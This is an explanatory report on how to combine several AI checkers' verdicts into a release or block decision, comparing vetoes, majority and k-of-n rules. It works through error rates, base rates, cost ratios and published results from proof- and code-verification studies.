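# Severity-weighted consensus rules in AI verification

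## The two errors and the rules for combining checkers

Severity-weighted consensus rules combine several AI checkers' reports on one piece of work into a single decision to release the work, block it or send it to a person. Such a rule sets how many objections are enough to block, whether some checkers count for more than others, and whether one serious fault outweighs any number of approvals. Developers need these rules when no automatic test can show that the work is right, as with proofs in ordinary mathematical language and many code changes. Experts could review this work by hand, but language models can produce it faster than experts can review it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem.

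A contest problem asks for every function f from the integers to the integers with f(x − f(xy)) = f(x)f(1 − y) for all x and y. One proof in a benchmark of olympiad solutions lists five such functions, and human graders gave it full marks, 7 out of 7. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-5 check the proof, and it flagged a gap. In two branches of the argument, the proof assumes which integers f sends to zero, so it never rules out a sixth function. The researchers reread the proof and agreed that the gap was real.

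Suppose three checkers read this proof, and two pass it while the third raises GPT-5's objection. (The panel is hypothetical, but the objection is real.) Majority rule would accept the proof despite its gap. A rule that lets any single objection block a proof would stop it, but would also block every sound proof that at least one of the three checkers misreads as flawed.

*Adversarial Review* (2026) uses a panel of this kind. Three AI reviewers read the same code change in parallel, without seeing one another's answers. Each returns accept or reject, a confidence score from 1 to 5 and, if it rejects the change, a list of errors. Another model, the meta-reviewer, then makes a single decision. A fixed rule would instead make that decision by arithmetic. Anyone who knows how often the checkers err, and how often they err together, can work out the rule's error rate in advance.

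### Terms

An *item* is the piece of work under review, such as a proof, a code change or an answer, and it is either *sound* or *faulty*. A *checker* is a model, a person or a single run of a model that examines an item and reports back. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, run one verifier five times before they accept an olympiad solution, and each run counts as a checker. A *finding* is a specific fault that a checker claims to have found. An *objection* is a checker's vote to block the item. A checker can report a finding without objecting. For example, Huang and Yang instruct their checkers to mention typos and small slips but pass the proof anyway. A *severity grade* is an estimate of how much harm the fault in a finding would do after release. This report uses two grades, ordinary and critical, unless a source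 uses others.

A *false alarm* is a sound item that the rule blocks, and a *missed error* is a faulty item that it releases. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty items that the rule blocks, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that it blocks. For a single checker, both rates count objections instead of blocks. The *base rate* is the share of incoming items that are faulty.

Plain accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is a poor measure of a checker because it depends on the base rate. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback that other models had written on students' faulty programs. Only about 7.5% of the human-labeled feedback was invalid, so a checker that passed everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time. Among attempts at hard research problems, sound ones are rare, so a checker can reach high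 accuracy by rejecting everything, as Nie and colleagues point out.

Papers differ in which class they call positive, so "true positive rate" does not always mean the same thing. Jain and colleagues count valid feedback as positive, so their true positive rate of over 96% for most models means a false-alarm rate under 4%. Their catch rate is the true negative rate, which was typically below 25%. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) appears to count faulty code as positive. If so, its true positive rate of 76.1% is a catch rate, and its false positive rate of 50% means that the system blocked half of the sound code. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) measures detection as recall, which is also a catch rate. From here on, this report uses only "catch rate" and "false-alarm rate", with the conversions below.

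| Positive class | Name for the catch rate | Name for the false-alarm rate | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound items | true negative rate | false negative rate, or 1 − true positive rate | Huang and colleagues; Jain and colleagues; Nie and colleagues |
| Faulty items | true positive rate, recall, sensitivity | false positive rate | *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*; *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* |

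### The rules

Here n is the number of checkers, m is the number that object, and c is the number of critical findings in their reports. In the weighted vote, wᵢ is the weight of checker i, and vᵢ is 1 if that checker objects and 0 if it does not.

| Rule | Blocks the item when | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| One-objection veto | any checker objects | m ≥ 1 |
| Majority | more than half of the checkers object | m > n/2 |
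| k-of-n rule | at least k checkers object | m ≥ k |
| Weighted vote | the weights of the objecting checkers add up to more than a threshold T | w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ > T |
| Critical-finding trigger | any checker reports a critical finding, whatever the others report | c ≥ 1 |
| Mixed rule | any checker reports a critical finding, or at least k checkers object over ordinary ones | c ≥ 1 or m ≥ k |

The veto and the majority are both k-of-n rules, which block an item when at least k of n checkers object. The veto is k = 1, so release needs unanimous approval. A majority among three checkers is k = 2. At k = n, an item gets through unless every checker objects. Nie and colleagues call the two extremes pessimistic and optimistic voting. A designer can also choose a threshold in between. Jain and colleagues settled on k = 4 among 14 checkers, which they called a minority veto.

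With equal weights, a weighted vote becomes a k-of-n rule. With unequal weights, any checker whose weight exceeds T has a veto. Designers can set the weights by reliability or by subject. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* uses four agents, weighted 0.45 for security, 0.35 for correctness, 0.15 for performance and 0.05 for style. It adds up the agents' scores, whereas the formula above adds up votes.

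The critical-finding trigger and the mixed rule require graded findings as well as votes. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a tool in which several agents examine a code change and tag each finding by severity. The tool never blocks a change, but it publishes the number of findings at each severity level, which a team's own software can read. A team that refuses to merge if there are any important findings has built a critical-finding trigger. The four-agent system uses something closer to a mixed rule. One high-severity security finding or two high-severity correctness findings block the code, while performance and style findings never block it alone.

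The checkers' instructions matter here as much as the formula. If every checker objects only to critical faults, the one-objection veto and the critical-finding trigger are the same rule. Huang and colleagues come close to this by telling checkers to reject a proof only for errors that undermine it.

*Escalation* is a third outcome, in which the item goes to a human reviewer. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) gives a formula with all three outcomes. The system rejects if an evaluator with veto rights rejects, or if the number of rejections reaches a limit r. If neither happens, it approves when the approvals reach a quorum and escalates otherwise. With r = 2, a quorum of three and no veto holders, the two-to-one split over the proof above goes to a mathematician.

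Human review can also follow a pass rather than a rejection. For Nie and colleagues, an expert reviews every item that passes, and only rejection is automatic. A false alarm is therefore final, because nobody looks at the item again, while a missed error takes an expert some time to read. In a code pipeline that merges whatever passes, by contrast, missed errors get no further review.

### Reliability, severity and cost

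A checker's reliability, the severity of a reported fault and the consequences of each error are easily confused. Reliability is a property of the checker and consists of its catch rate and false-alarm rate, which can be measured only from a record over many items of known quality. Severity is a property of the fault, while the consequences of an error fall on whoever has to live with the decision.

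Huang and colleagues illustrate the first distinction. They read GPT-5's objections to 20 proofs that had received full marks. Nine objections identified critical errors that the human graders had overlooked, nine identified real but minor flaws, and two were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much weaker checker, 18 of 20 were nonsense. The researchers were grading objections from their own method, so the exact split deserves some caution, but that hardly explains such a wide gap between the two models. A nonsense objection is a failure of reliability. An objection to a minor flaw is a matter of severity, because the checker read the proof correctly but set the bar for blocking too low. A rule that only counts objections treats the two the same. The benchmark had scored all 40 objections as false alarms, including the nine that identified critical errors, so a published false-alarm rate depends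 on the accuracy of the benchmark's labels.

A checker can assign the wrong severity to a finding. Huang and Yang sort findings into critical errors and justification gaps (steps whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete). Their impression, which they did not formally measure, is that a reported critical error is sometimes less than critical, though it almost always needs some revision. The right grade also depends on what the item is for. Nie and colleagues, who grade findings as not real, minor or substantial, remark that minor errors can cause severe accidents in production but be harmless in a proof sketch.

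The damage from a missed error grows with the severity of the fault, but the damage from a false alarm does not. Blocking a sound code change wastes the same amount of time whether the checker called the imaginary fault ordinary or critical. A critical grade therefore justifies blocking on weaker evidence only to the extent that the fault has a fair chance of being real. Which error does more harm also depends on the field. Nie and colleagues first cap the false-alarm rate and then look for the highest catch rate, because a rejected valid solution may be a lost discovery. A team that ships payment software would probably set a minimum catch rate first and then look for the lowest false-alarm rate.

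### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first mathematical result on combining fallible judges. Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and each voter is independently right with the same probability p, greater than one half. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with n and approaches 1. With three voters and p = 0.8, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

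This reasoning treats both errors alike and assumes independent votes, so it does not establish that majority voting among as many checkers as possible is the best rule.

A single p combines accuracy on faulty items with accuracy on sound ones. Suppose 7.5% of items are faulty and three checkers each have a catch rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, about the limits that Jain and colleagues report for most of their models. Each checker alone is right about 91% of the time. If their errors are independent within each class, their majority is right about 93% of the time, but it catches only 16% of the faulty items, down from 25%. A majority needs two objections, and two checkers seldom flag the same fault when each misses most faults. Adding more checkers of the same kind would lower the majority's catch rate further.

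A later version, the conditional jury theorem, addresses this problem with a stronger condition. In a court, each judge must be right more often than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). For checkers, that means a catch rate above 50% and a false-alarm rate below 50%. The theorem only compares majority votes in larger groups with those in smaller groups, not majority votes with vetoes. It also treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, even when one does more damage.

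The independence assumption is harder to defend. Checkers who never see one another's answers can still make the same errors, because they may share concepts, methods or misleading evidence. The effect is large for AI checkers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) treats ten AI judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 as equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

One can try to restore independence by considering only cases with the same common causes, such as proofs with a certain kind of plausible gap. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some of these narrow groups will consist of misleading cases, in which most voters are wrong more often than right, so the competence assumption fails. Independence and competence almost never hold together in a realistic problem.

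### A running example

To compare the rules, suppose a team receives 1,000 items a day, of which 100 are faulty and 900 are sound, a 10% base rate of faults. Three checkers examine every item. Each objects to 70% of the faulty items and 10% of the sound ones. Their errors are independent, so among faulty items, one checker's objection does not change the probability that the others object, and the same is true among sound items.

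These checkers satisfy the conditional jury theorem, since each is right on 70% of faulty items and 90% of sound ones. To decide whether one, two or three objections should block an item, the team still needs to know how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

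## How many objections should block an item

The right number depends on how many faulty items and how many sound ones draw each count of objections. When checkers err independently, the binomial formula gives those numbers. Write d for one checker's catch rate and f for its false-alarm rate. The probability that exactly j of n checkers object to a faulty item is

C(n, j) × dʲ × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j checkers out of n. For a sound item, f replaces d. In the running example, the chance that two particular checkers object to a faulty item and the third passes it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. Any of the three could be the one that passes it, so 3 × 0.147 = 44.1% of faulty items draw exactly two objections. The same calculation for every j sorts the day's 1,000 items like this:

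| Objections | Faulty items (of 100) | Sound items (of 900) | Share of the group that is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 656.1 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 18.9 | 218.7 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 44.1 | 24.3 | 64.5% |
| 3 | 34.3 | 0.9 | 97.4% |

The error rates of a k-of-n rule are sums of these terms:

catch rate of the rule = Σ C(n, j) dʲ (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

false-alarm rate of the rule = Σ C(n, j) fʲ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

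| Objections needed to block | Catch rate | Missed errors a day | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (veto) | 97.3% | 2.7 | 27.1% | 244 |
| 2 (majority) | 78.4% | 21.6 | 2.8% | 25 |
| 3 (all) | 34.3% | 65.7 | 0.1% | 0.9 |

At one extreme, a one-objection veto misses a fault only if every checker misses it, which has probability (1 − d)ⁿ. At the other, a rule that blocks only when all n checkers object raises a false alarm with probability fⁿ. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives both formulas. It also reports results under both extremes and under majority, using one model to check each chain of reasoning three times.

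These formulas cover only the error that shrinks as the panel grows. The veto's false-alarm rate, 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, grows with the panel and would reach 65% with ten checkers like those in the example. Sah and Stiglitz (1984) found the same trade-off in organisations in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. Organisations that need approval at every level reject more good projects, while those that act on any single approval accept more bad ones.

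Only 8% of items with exactly one objection are faulty, compared with a base rate of 10%, because the two checkers' passes together are stronger evidence than the third checker's objection. A veto can still be the right rule, but only when missed errors do serious harm.

### The break-even cost ratio

Let L be the harm of a missed error, measured in false alarms. L = 5 means releasing one faulty item is as bad as blocking five sound ones. Blocking an item avoids a loss of L if the item is faulty and causes a loss of 1 if it is sound. The team should therefore block items with j objections when L times the number of faulty items among those items exceeds the number of sound ones.

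Bayes' rule converts the chance of j objections given a fault into the chance of a fault given j objections. With b for the base rate, it turns the condition into

L > (1 − b)/b × (f/d)ʲ × ((1 − f)/(1 − d))ⁿ⁻ʲ

The right-hand side, the *break-even cost ratio* for j objections, equals the number of sound items per faulty item in the group. For one objection in the example, it is 9 × 1/7 × 3² ≈ 11.6, the same as 218.7 divided by 18.9. For two objections, it is 9 × (1/7)² × 3 ≈ 0.55.

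One objection should be enough to block an item only if a missed error is more than about 11.6 times as bad as a false alarm. If the ratio is between 0.55 and 11.6, the team should require two objections, and below 0.55 it should require all three. Above 243, even an item with no objections is too risky to release, and below about 0.026 nothing is worth blocking. In both of these cases the decision is the same whatever the checkers find, so paying for them is a waste of money.

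If L = 5, the veto's daily loss is 2.7 × 5 + 244 ≈ 257 false-alarm units, compared with 133 for requiring two objections and 329 for requiring three. At L = 20, the loss is 298 for the veto and 457 for the two-objection rule, so the veto does better.

The team only has to judge whether a missed error is worse than about a dozen false alarms, which many teams could do without a study. The range in which two objections are best is wide because each additional objection divides the break-even by d(1 − f)/(f(1 − d)), which is 21 here. With weaker checkers this factor is smaller, so the ranges are narrower and the choice of k is more sensitive to the estimate of L.

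The break-even also explains why it is enough to count objections. When checkers are independent and equally good, the evidence against an item depends only on how many of them object, and it grows with each objection. No other rule based on the same votes can therefore do better than a threshold. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error* works out the conditions for this in a wider class of systems, including relay circuits and juries. If some checkers are better than others, their votes need to be weighted.

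### How the base rate moves the break-even

The base rate enters through the factor (1 − b)/b, the number of sound items per faulty one in the whole stream. With the same three checkers, the best rule changes as follows:

| Base rate | Three objections are best if L is below | Two are best if L is between | One is enough if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.1 | 6.1 and 127 | 127 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.2 and 24 | 24 |
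| 10% | 0.55 | 0.55 and 11.6 | 11.6 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.24 and 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.06 and 1.3 | 1.3 |

When half of the items are faulty, a veto is worthwhile as soon as a missed error is slightly worse than a false alarm. When one item in a hundred is faulty, a missed error has to be as bad as 127 false alarms for a veto to be worthwhile. The relevant base rate is the share of faulty items among those that reach the checkers. A team that adds automatic tests before its panel, or switches to a better code-writing model, lowers that share and should reconsider its veto even if the checkers have not changed.

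Critical faults have a high L, which favours a veto, but they are usually rarer than ordinary faults, which favours requiring more objections. Suppose the checkers vote only on whether an item has a critical fault, and 1% of items do. Even if a missed critical fault is as bad as 100 false alarms, one objection is not enough to justify blocking an item, at least with checkers of this quality.

### Sah and Stiglitz's committee model

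Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, solved the same problem for committees that choose investment projects. Each of a committee's n members votes for or against every project. A share α of the projects are good, and each of these earns z₁ if the committee accepts it. The rest are bad, and each loses z₂ if accepted. A member approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with the smaller probability p₂. The committee accepts a project if it gets at least a certain number of approvals.

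Sah and Stiglitz write k for the number of approvals an item needs, but here k counts objections, so this report writes a for approvals. An item that needs a approvals from n checkers fails once n − a + 1 of them object, so k = n − a + 1. With three checkers, requiring unanimous approval (a = 3) means that one objection blocks the item (k = 1). Their p₁ is 1 − f in this report's notation, p₂ is 1 − d, α is 1 − b, and z₂/z₁ is L.

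Let h₁ and h₂ be the probabilities that the committee accepts a good and a bad project. Its members cost the same whatever the threshold, so the best threshold is the one that maximises

h₁ − βh₂, where β = (1 − α)z₂/(αz₁)

The number β combines the base rate and the costs. Accepting projects blindly would, on average, break even at β = 1, lose money above 1, and make money below 1.

Now raise the requirement from a approvals to a + 1. The only projects affected are those with exactly a approvals, which the committee used to accept and now rejects. The change pays if the bad projects in that group, weighted by β, outweigh the good ones. As a rises, expected profit climbs to a single peak and then falls, so it is enough to compare each threshold with its two neighbours. A threshold a that is neither zero nor n is best when

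(p₁/p₂)ᵃ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))ⁿ⁻ᵃ ≥ β ≥ (p₁/p₂)ᵃ⁻¹ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))ⁿ⁻ᵃ⁺¹

In the example, p₁/p₂ = 0.9/0.3 = 3 and (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂) = 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. Two approvals are best when β is between 3/49 and 9/7. At a 10% base rate, β = L/9, so L must be between 0.55 and 11.6, as before.

Their Proposition I describes when to depart from majority. In terms of objections, it has two halves:

- If β is above 1 and each checker misses faults more often than it raises false alarms, fewer objections than a majority should block.
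- If β is below 1 and each checker raises false alarms more often than it misses faults, more objections than a majority should be necessary.

If β = 1 and the two error rates are equal, majority rule is best. In that case, a single accuracy figure, like the p in Condorcet's theorem, fully describes a checker.

The proposition is worded slightly more strongly than the mathematics supports, because the inequalities that Sah and Stiglitz derive also allow majority itself in both halves. In the running example at L = 10, β is 1.1 and each checker has a 30% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate. Both conditions for fewer objections hold, yet two out of three is still the best rule. At L = 5, the conditions conflict because β is below 1 but misses are still the more common error. The proposition then doesn't settle which rule is best, and the full condition is needed.

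AI checkers can be lopsided in either direction, as two measurements in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) illustrate. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Three independent checkers with those rates would behave much like the ones in the example: at a 10% base rate, two objections are best for L between about 1.3 and 14. AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. With three independent checkers of that kind, a veto would block 78% of sound items. All three should have to object unless a missed error costs more than about 44 false alarms, and even then the rule catches 94% of faults. (The wrong answers in the AceMath test were artificially corrupted, so its catch rate on natural errors may well be lower.)

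Sah and Stiglitz show that adding a member to a committee raises the optimal number of approvals needed to pass an item, but by less than one, so the optimal number of objections needed to block it also rises. If checkers' rates of missed faults and false alarms are equal, each number rises by one for every two checkers added. If the rate of missed faults is higher, the required number of approvals rises faster than the required number of objections. With equal error rates, the best rule also moves closer to majority as the committee grows or its members become more accurate.

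Sah and Stiglitz reached the results on size with an approximation that treats whole numbers as continuous. Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, removed the approximation and gave the optimum directly. Translated into objections, the best k is the smallest whole number greater than

[n × ln((1 − f)/(1 − d)) + ln((1 − b)/(bL))] / ln(d(1 − f)/(f(1 − d)))

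For the example with L = 5, this comes to 1.28, so k = 2. The costs and the base rate appear only in the second term, which does not grow with n, so they shift the threshold by a fixed number of objections. The checkers' error rates determine how much the threshold rises as the panel grows. Here each added checker raises the expression by 0.36, so in a large panel about 36% of the checkers should have to object. Sah also proves that this increase always lies between f and d.

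*Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984) derives the special majority that maximises the chance of a correct decision. This majority depends on the members' ability, their number and the prior bias towards the status quo.

### Capping one error instead of pricing both

Some teams cannot estimate L even roughly. The harm from a missed error may fall on strangers, or a false alarm may destroy something whose value nobody knows yet. The standard solution, from *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933), is to limit the probability of one error and then choose the test that makes the other error as rare as possible within that limit. This method requires neither a cost ratio nor a base rate.

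Suppose the team in the example accepts a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. That rules out the veto, which has a false-alarm rate of 27.1%. Of the two remaining rules, the two-objection rule (k = 2) catches more faults, 78.4%, so the team picks it. If the limit is 2%, only k = 3 qualifies, and the catch rate drops to 34.3%. A team that instead insists on catching 95% of faults has to use the veto and accept 244 false alarms a day.

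With only three checkers, requiring one more or one fewer objection to block an item changes the false-alarm rate a lot, so the rule that stays within the 5% limit falls short of it. In theory, a team could reach 5% by also blocking a random 9% of the items with exactly one objection, which would bring the catch rate to 80.1%. But few authors would accept a random rejection, and adding checkers makes the changes between rules smaller.

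The limit is a value judgement, and it implies how bad a missed error is relative to a false alarm, even if nobody states this. A team that chooses k = 2 at a 10% base rate is acting as if one missed error were as bad as between 0.55 and 11.6 false alarms. After setting a limit, it helps to compute this range and check whether anyone would defend it.

The threshold also has to come from data, and one that met the limit on past items may break it on new ones. Nie and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which voted 16 times on each solution to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. They set the threshold using 100 solutions known to be sound. For a 5% limit, they allowed at most one of the 100 to score above the threshold, and for a 10% limit, at most five. These stricter counts keep the chance of choosing a threshold that breaks the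 limit to at most 10%.

The safety margin let many more faulty solutions through. Under the 5% limit no usable threshold existed, because at least two of the 100 sound solutions had drawn all 16 objections, so the rule blocked nothing. Under the 10% limit the rule needed 15 of 16 objections to block a solution. On new solutions it blocked 1 of 50 sound ones and caught 17 of 58 faulty ones, or 29.3%. When the researchers picked thresholds using the test solutions themselves, the average catch rates were 38.4% and 45.5%. Published results based on thresholds picked this way are therefore somewhat better than what a team would get in use.

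### What a threshold can change, and what more checkers can change

Each value of k gives one pair of error rates. Plotting the catch rate against the false-alarm rate for every k gives a series of points on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing k moves the team from one point to another, which always lowers one error rate and raises the other. Weighting the two errors and capping the rate of one are both ways to choose a point on the curve, but neither changes the curve itself.

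Each checker also has its own threshold for objecting, which depends on its instructions. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) studied groups whose members had already adjusted their thresholds to the base rate and the harm caused by each kind of error. It found that when false alarms are very harmful, the group should often act on less than a majority, because its members are already reluctant to raise the alarm and a strict group threshold would make the group miss almost everything.

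The same thing can happen with AI checkers. Suppose missed errors are very harmful (L = 20), and the team tells its three checkers to object whenever in doubt. Each now catches 90% of faults and raises false alarms on 30% of sound items. If the team also keeps the one-objection veto, it blocks 591 sound items a day. Requiring two objections catches 97.2% of faults and blocks 194 sound items a day, a better result than the veto gave with the original checkers, which objected less readily. A team should therefore measure d and f again after every change to the instructions, and only then choose k, so that it doesn't count the harm of missed errors twice.

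More independent checkers do move the curve. With L = 5 and the original error rates, the best rule for each panel size is:

| Checkers | Best k | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Daily cost in false-alarm units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70.0% | 10.0% | 240 |
| 3 | 2 | 78.4% | 2.8% | 133 |
| 5 | 2 | 96.9% | 8.1% | 89 |
| 9 | 4 | 97.5% | 0.8% | 20 |

Nine checkers with a threshold of four objections (k = 4) catch as many faults as the three-checker veto and raise about 7 false alarms a day instead of 244. The threshold has to grow with the panel, because a veto with nine checkers would block 61% of the team's sound items.

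According to Marshall and colleagues, the share of checkers in a large panel who must object to block an item has to lie between f and d. As the panel grows, the share that objects settles near d for faulty items and near f for sound ones, so any threshold between f and d separates faulty items from sound ones. A majority threshold meets this condition only if d is above one half and f is below it. For checkers that catch 25% of faults and raise 4% false alarms, like those in the earlier majority example, the threshold has to lie between 4% and 25%, and a large panel under majority rule would release practically everything. In one of Marshall and colleagues' simulations, large groups under majority rule were right 70% of the time, less often than their members were alone. Raising the threshold to 75% of the votes brought the groups close to perfect accuracy.

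Sah and Stiglitz make the same point about the limit and add that nobody reaches it, because every evaluation costs something. The gains from enlarging real panels also tend to run out early. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, pooled radiologists' judgements and found that larger groups both caught more true cases and raised fewer false alarms. There was little further improvement beyond about nine radiologists.

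Adding more runs of one model stops helping for a different reason. When Nie and colleagues increased the number of votes per solution from 16 to 64, choosing the best threshold under a 5% false-alarm limit each time, the catch rate went from 41.4% to 39.7% on the Putnam problems and stayed at 35.6% on a set of research-level problems. More votes give a better estimate of how often the model rejects a given solution. But if the model rejects a sound proof in 80% of its runs and a faulty one in 60%, more runs won't put the two in the right order. The table above assumes this never happens, and dependence between checkers makes real panels perform worse than the table suggests.

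Nie and colleagues got better results with a different kind of check, in which the same model first searched each Putnam solution for possible errors and then judged each proposed error separately. Under the same 5% limit, the average catch rate rose from 38.4% to 70.4%.

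## What a one-objection veto has done in tests with AI checkers

How well a veto works depends on how often checkers miss faults and how often they report faults that don't exist. Since late 2025 several groups have measured both, mostly on mathematical proofs and code. In some tests the veto caught many more faults while blocking a modest number of sound items, but in others it blocked almost half of the sound items.

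### Four objections out of fourteen

Jain and colleagues had language models comment on the mistakes in 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Human experts labelled almost 6,000 comments, from six of these models, as valid or invalid. About 450 were invalid, because the advice was wrong or referred to code that was not in the program. Fourteen models then acted as checkers, each judging every comment with access to the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version and the test results.

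Most of these checkers caught under 25% of the invalid comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but also raised the most false alarms, on 16.2% of valid comments. A majority vote of all 14 checkers caught only 19.2% of invalid comments. When four objections were enough to block a comment, the catch rate rose to 30.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%.

The researchers used the human labels to choose four as the threshold. A team without labelled items could not have known to choose four, and that threshold may do worse on new material.

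In 9.7% of cases a checker returned no usable verdict, for example because it misquoted the comment or broke the required format. A missing verdict worked like an objection under the majority rule, which required eight approvals, and like an approval under the four-objection rule, which counts objections. After the researchers repaired the formatting, only 3.5% of verdicts were missing. The majority rule improved a great deal, and the four-objection rule hardly changed. Part of the four-objection rule's advantage on the raw data therefore came from how it treated missing verdicts. Counting them as approvals suited this data because over 92% of the comments were valid. A panel that decides whether to release software would need to treat missing verdicts differently, since otherwise an item could pass because its checkers had crashed.

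The paper's main result is a "maximum error" of 2.8% for the four-objection rule, compared with 4.8% for the majority rule after the repair. To assess each of the six comment-writing models, Jain and colleagues estimated the share of its comments that were valid and compared the estimate with the human labels. The maximum error is the largest gap for any of the six models, in percentage points, not an error rate on single comments. For example, the experts accepted 92.8% of the comments by Qwen Coder Plus, while one checker accepted 75.2%, a gap of 17.6 points.

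Wrong verdicts on single comments can cancel out in such an estimate. Suppose 75 of 1,000 comments are invalid. With the error rates above, the four-objection rule blocks about 65 comments, close to the correct 75. But only 23 of those 65 are invalid, so the rule wrongly blocks 42 valid comments and lets 52 invalid ones through.

A strict one-objection veto would have caught about 74% of the invalid comments, because all 14 checkers missed the other 26% (a figure caption gives 29%). It would also have blocked up to 42% of the valid comments, because all 14 checkers correctly accepted only about 58% of them. The true share blocked is probably lower, since some of the 42% may have had a missing verdict and no objection. Lowering the threshold from four objections to one would catch about 32 more invalid comments per 1,000 comments checked and block up to 347 more valid ones, which is up to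 about 11 valid comments blocked for each additional invalid one caught.

Fourteen independent checkers that each caught 25% of faults would together miss only 2%, but the checkers in this test missed 26%. The independence formula is much more accurate for false alarms. If each checker has a 4% false-alarm rate, the formula predicts that the veto would block 43% of valid comments, about the same as the upper limit from the data. The checkers were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may have different error rates.

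### Any objection against a majority

Huang and colleagues had a model read each of 300 human-graded solutions to olympiad problems several times, and compared majority voting with a one-objection veto as ways to combine the verdicts. Performance rose steadily with the number of readings under the veto but hardly changed under majority voting.

The researchers' explanation is that any single reading of a proof is unlikely to find an error, so repeated readings give the model more chances. Suppose each reading has a 30% chance of spotting a particular gap, independently of the others. With twelve readings, there is a 98.6% chance that at least one spots it, but only about a 4% chance that a majority do. The veto also needs false objections to be rare, and the researchers argue that they are, because current models usually reason soundly before pointing to an error.

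They also tried a more careful kind of reading. The model first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and the proof fails as soon as one check finds an error. In the version that they used most, this takes at most seven checks, and no part is shorter than six lines. With GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 0.923 for a single reading to 0.857, so the false-alarm rate rose from 7.7% to 14.3%. The catch rate rose to 84.2%, from about 68%. (The 68% follows from the balanced score that the researchers report for a single reading.)

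In this comparison, the model both looks at smaller parts and gets more chances to object. Repeated readings of the full proof separate the two changes, because they add only chances to object. The balanced score (the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of correct proofs accepted) was 0.78 for a single reading, 0.87 for twelve full readings with a veto, and 0.85 for the method that splits the proof. The veto can therefore produce the whole gain without splitting, but twelve readings cost about 7 cents per proof, compared with 1.4 cents for the splitting method and 0.6 cents for a single reading.

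The veto also helped a much weaker model. With twelve readings, Qwen3-30B-A3B's balanced score rose from 0.52 to 0.77, although 18 of the 20 false alarms that the researchers examined from the splitting method were nonsense. These results are compatible because the hand review described the content of the false alarms, not their frequency, and a model that misses many faults can gain a lot from more readings. But the balanced score gives equal weight to accuracy on sound proofs and on faulty ones, regardless of how common each is. If nearly all the proofs were sound, the same increase could come with far more false alarms than caught errors.

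In another experiment, a model wrote a proof, the checkers looked for errors, and the model revised the proof after every objection. The researchers graded Gemini 3 Pro Preview's proofs for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model scored 13 of 42 points without checking, 17 with twelve readings and a veto, and 22 with the splitting method. In a loop like this, a false alarm leads to another revision instead of the rejection of the whole proof, so a team can tolerate more false alarms. But a revision can also spoil a good proof, as the researchers saw on another set of contest problems. On one olympiad problem, the score fell from 6 without checking to 4 with either kind of checking. Six problems are too few to measure how much the loop helps.

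### Errors in the benchmark's labels

A short formula shows how wrong labels distort a measured false-alarm rate. Let m be the share of items labelled sound that are really faulty, F the rule's true false-alarm rate, and C the share of those hidden faults that it catches. Then

measured false-alarm rate = (1 − m)F + mC

A perfect panel, with F = 0 and C = 1, would still have a measured false-alarm rate of m. As the checkers improve, label errors make up a larger share of their apparent false alarms.

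The hand review by Huang and colleagues fits this formula, since nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's false alarms were nonsense and few of GPT-5's were. In the same review, 10 of 20 false alarms from GPT-5-mini were critical errors that the graders had missed, 6 were minor flaws and 4 were nonsense. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 8 of 10 were critical errors and 2 were nonsense.

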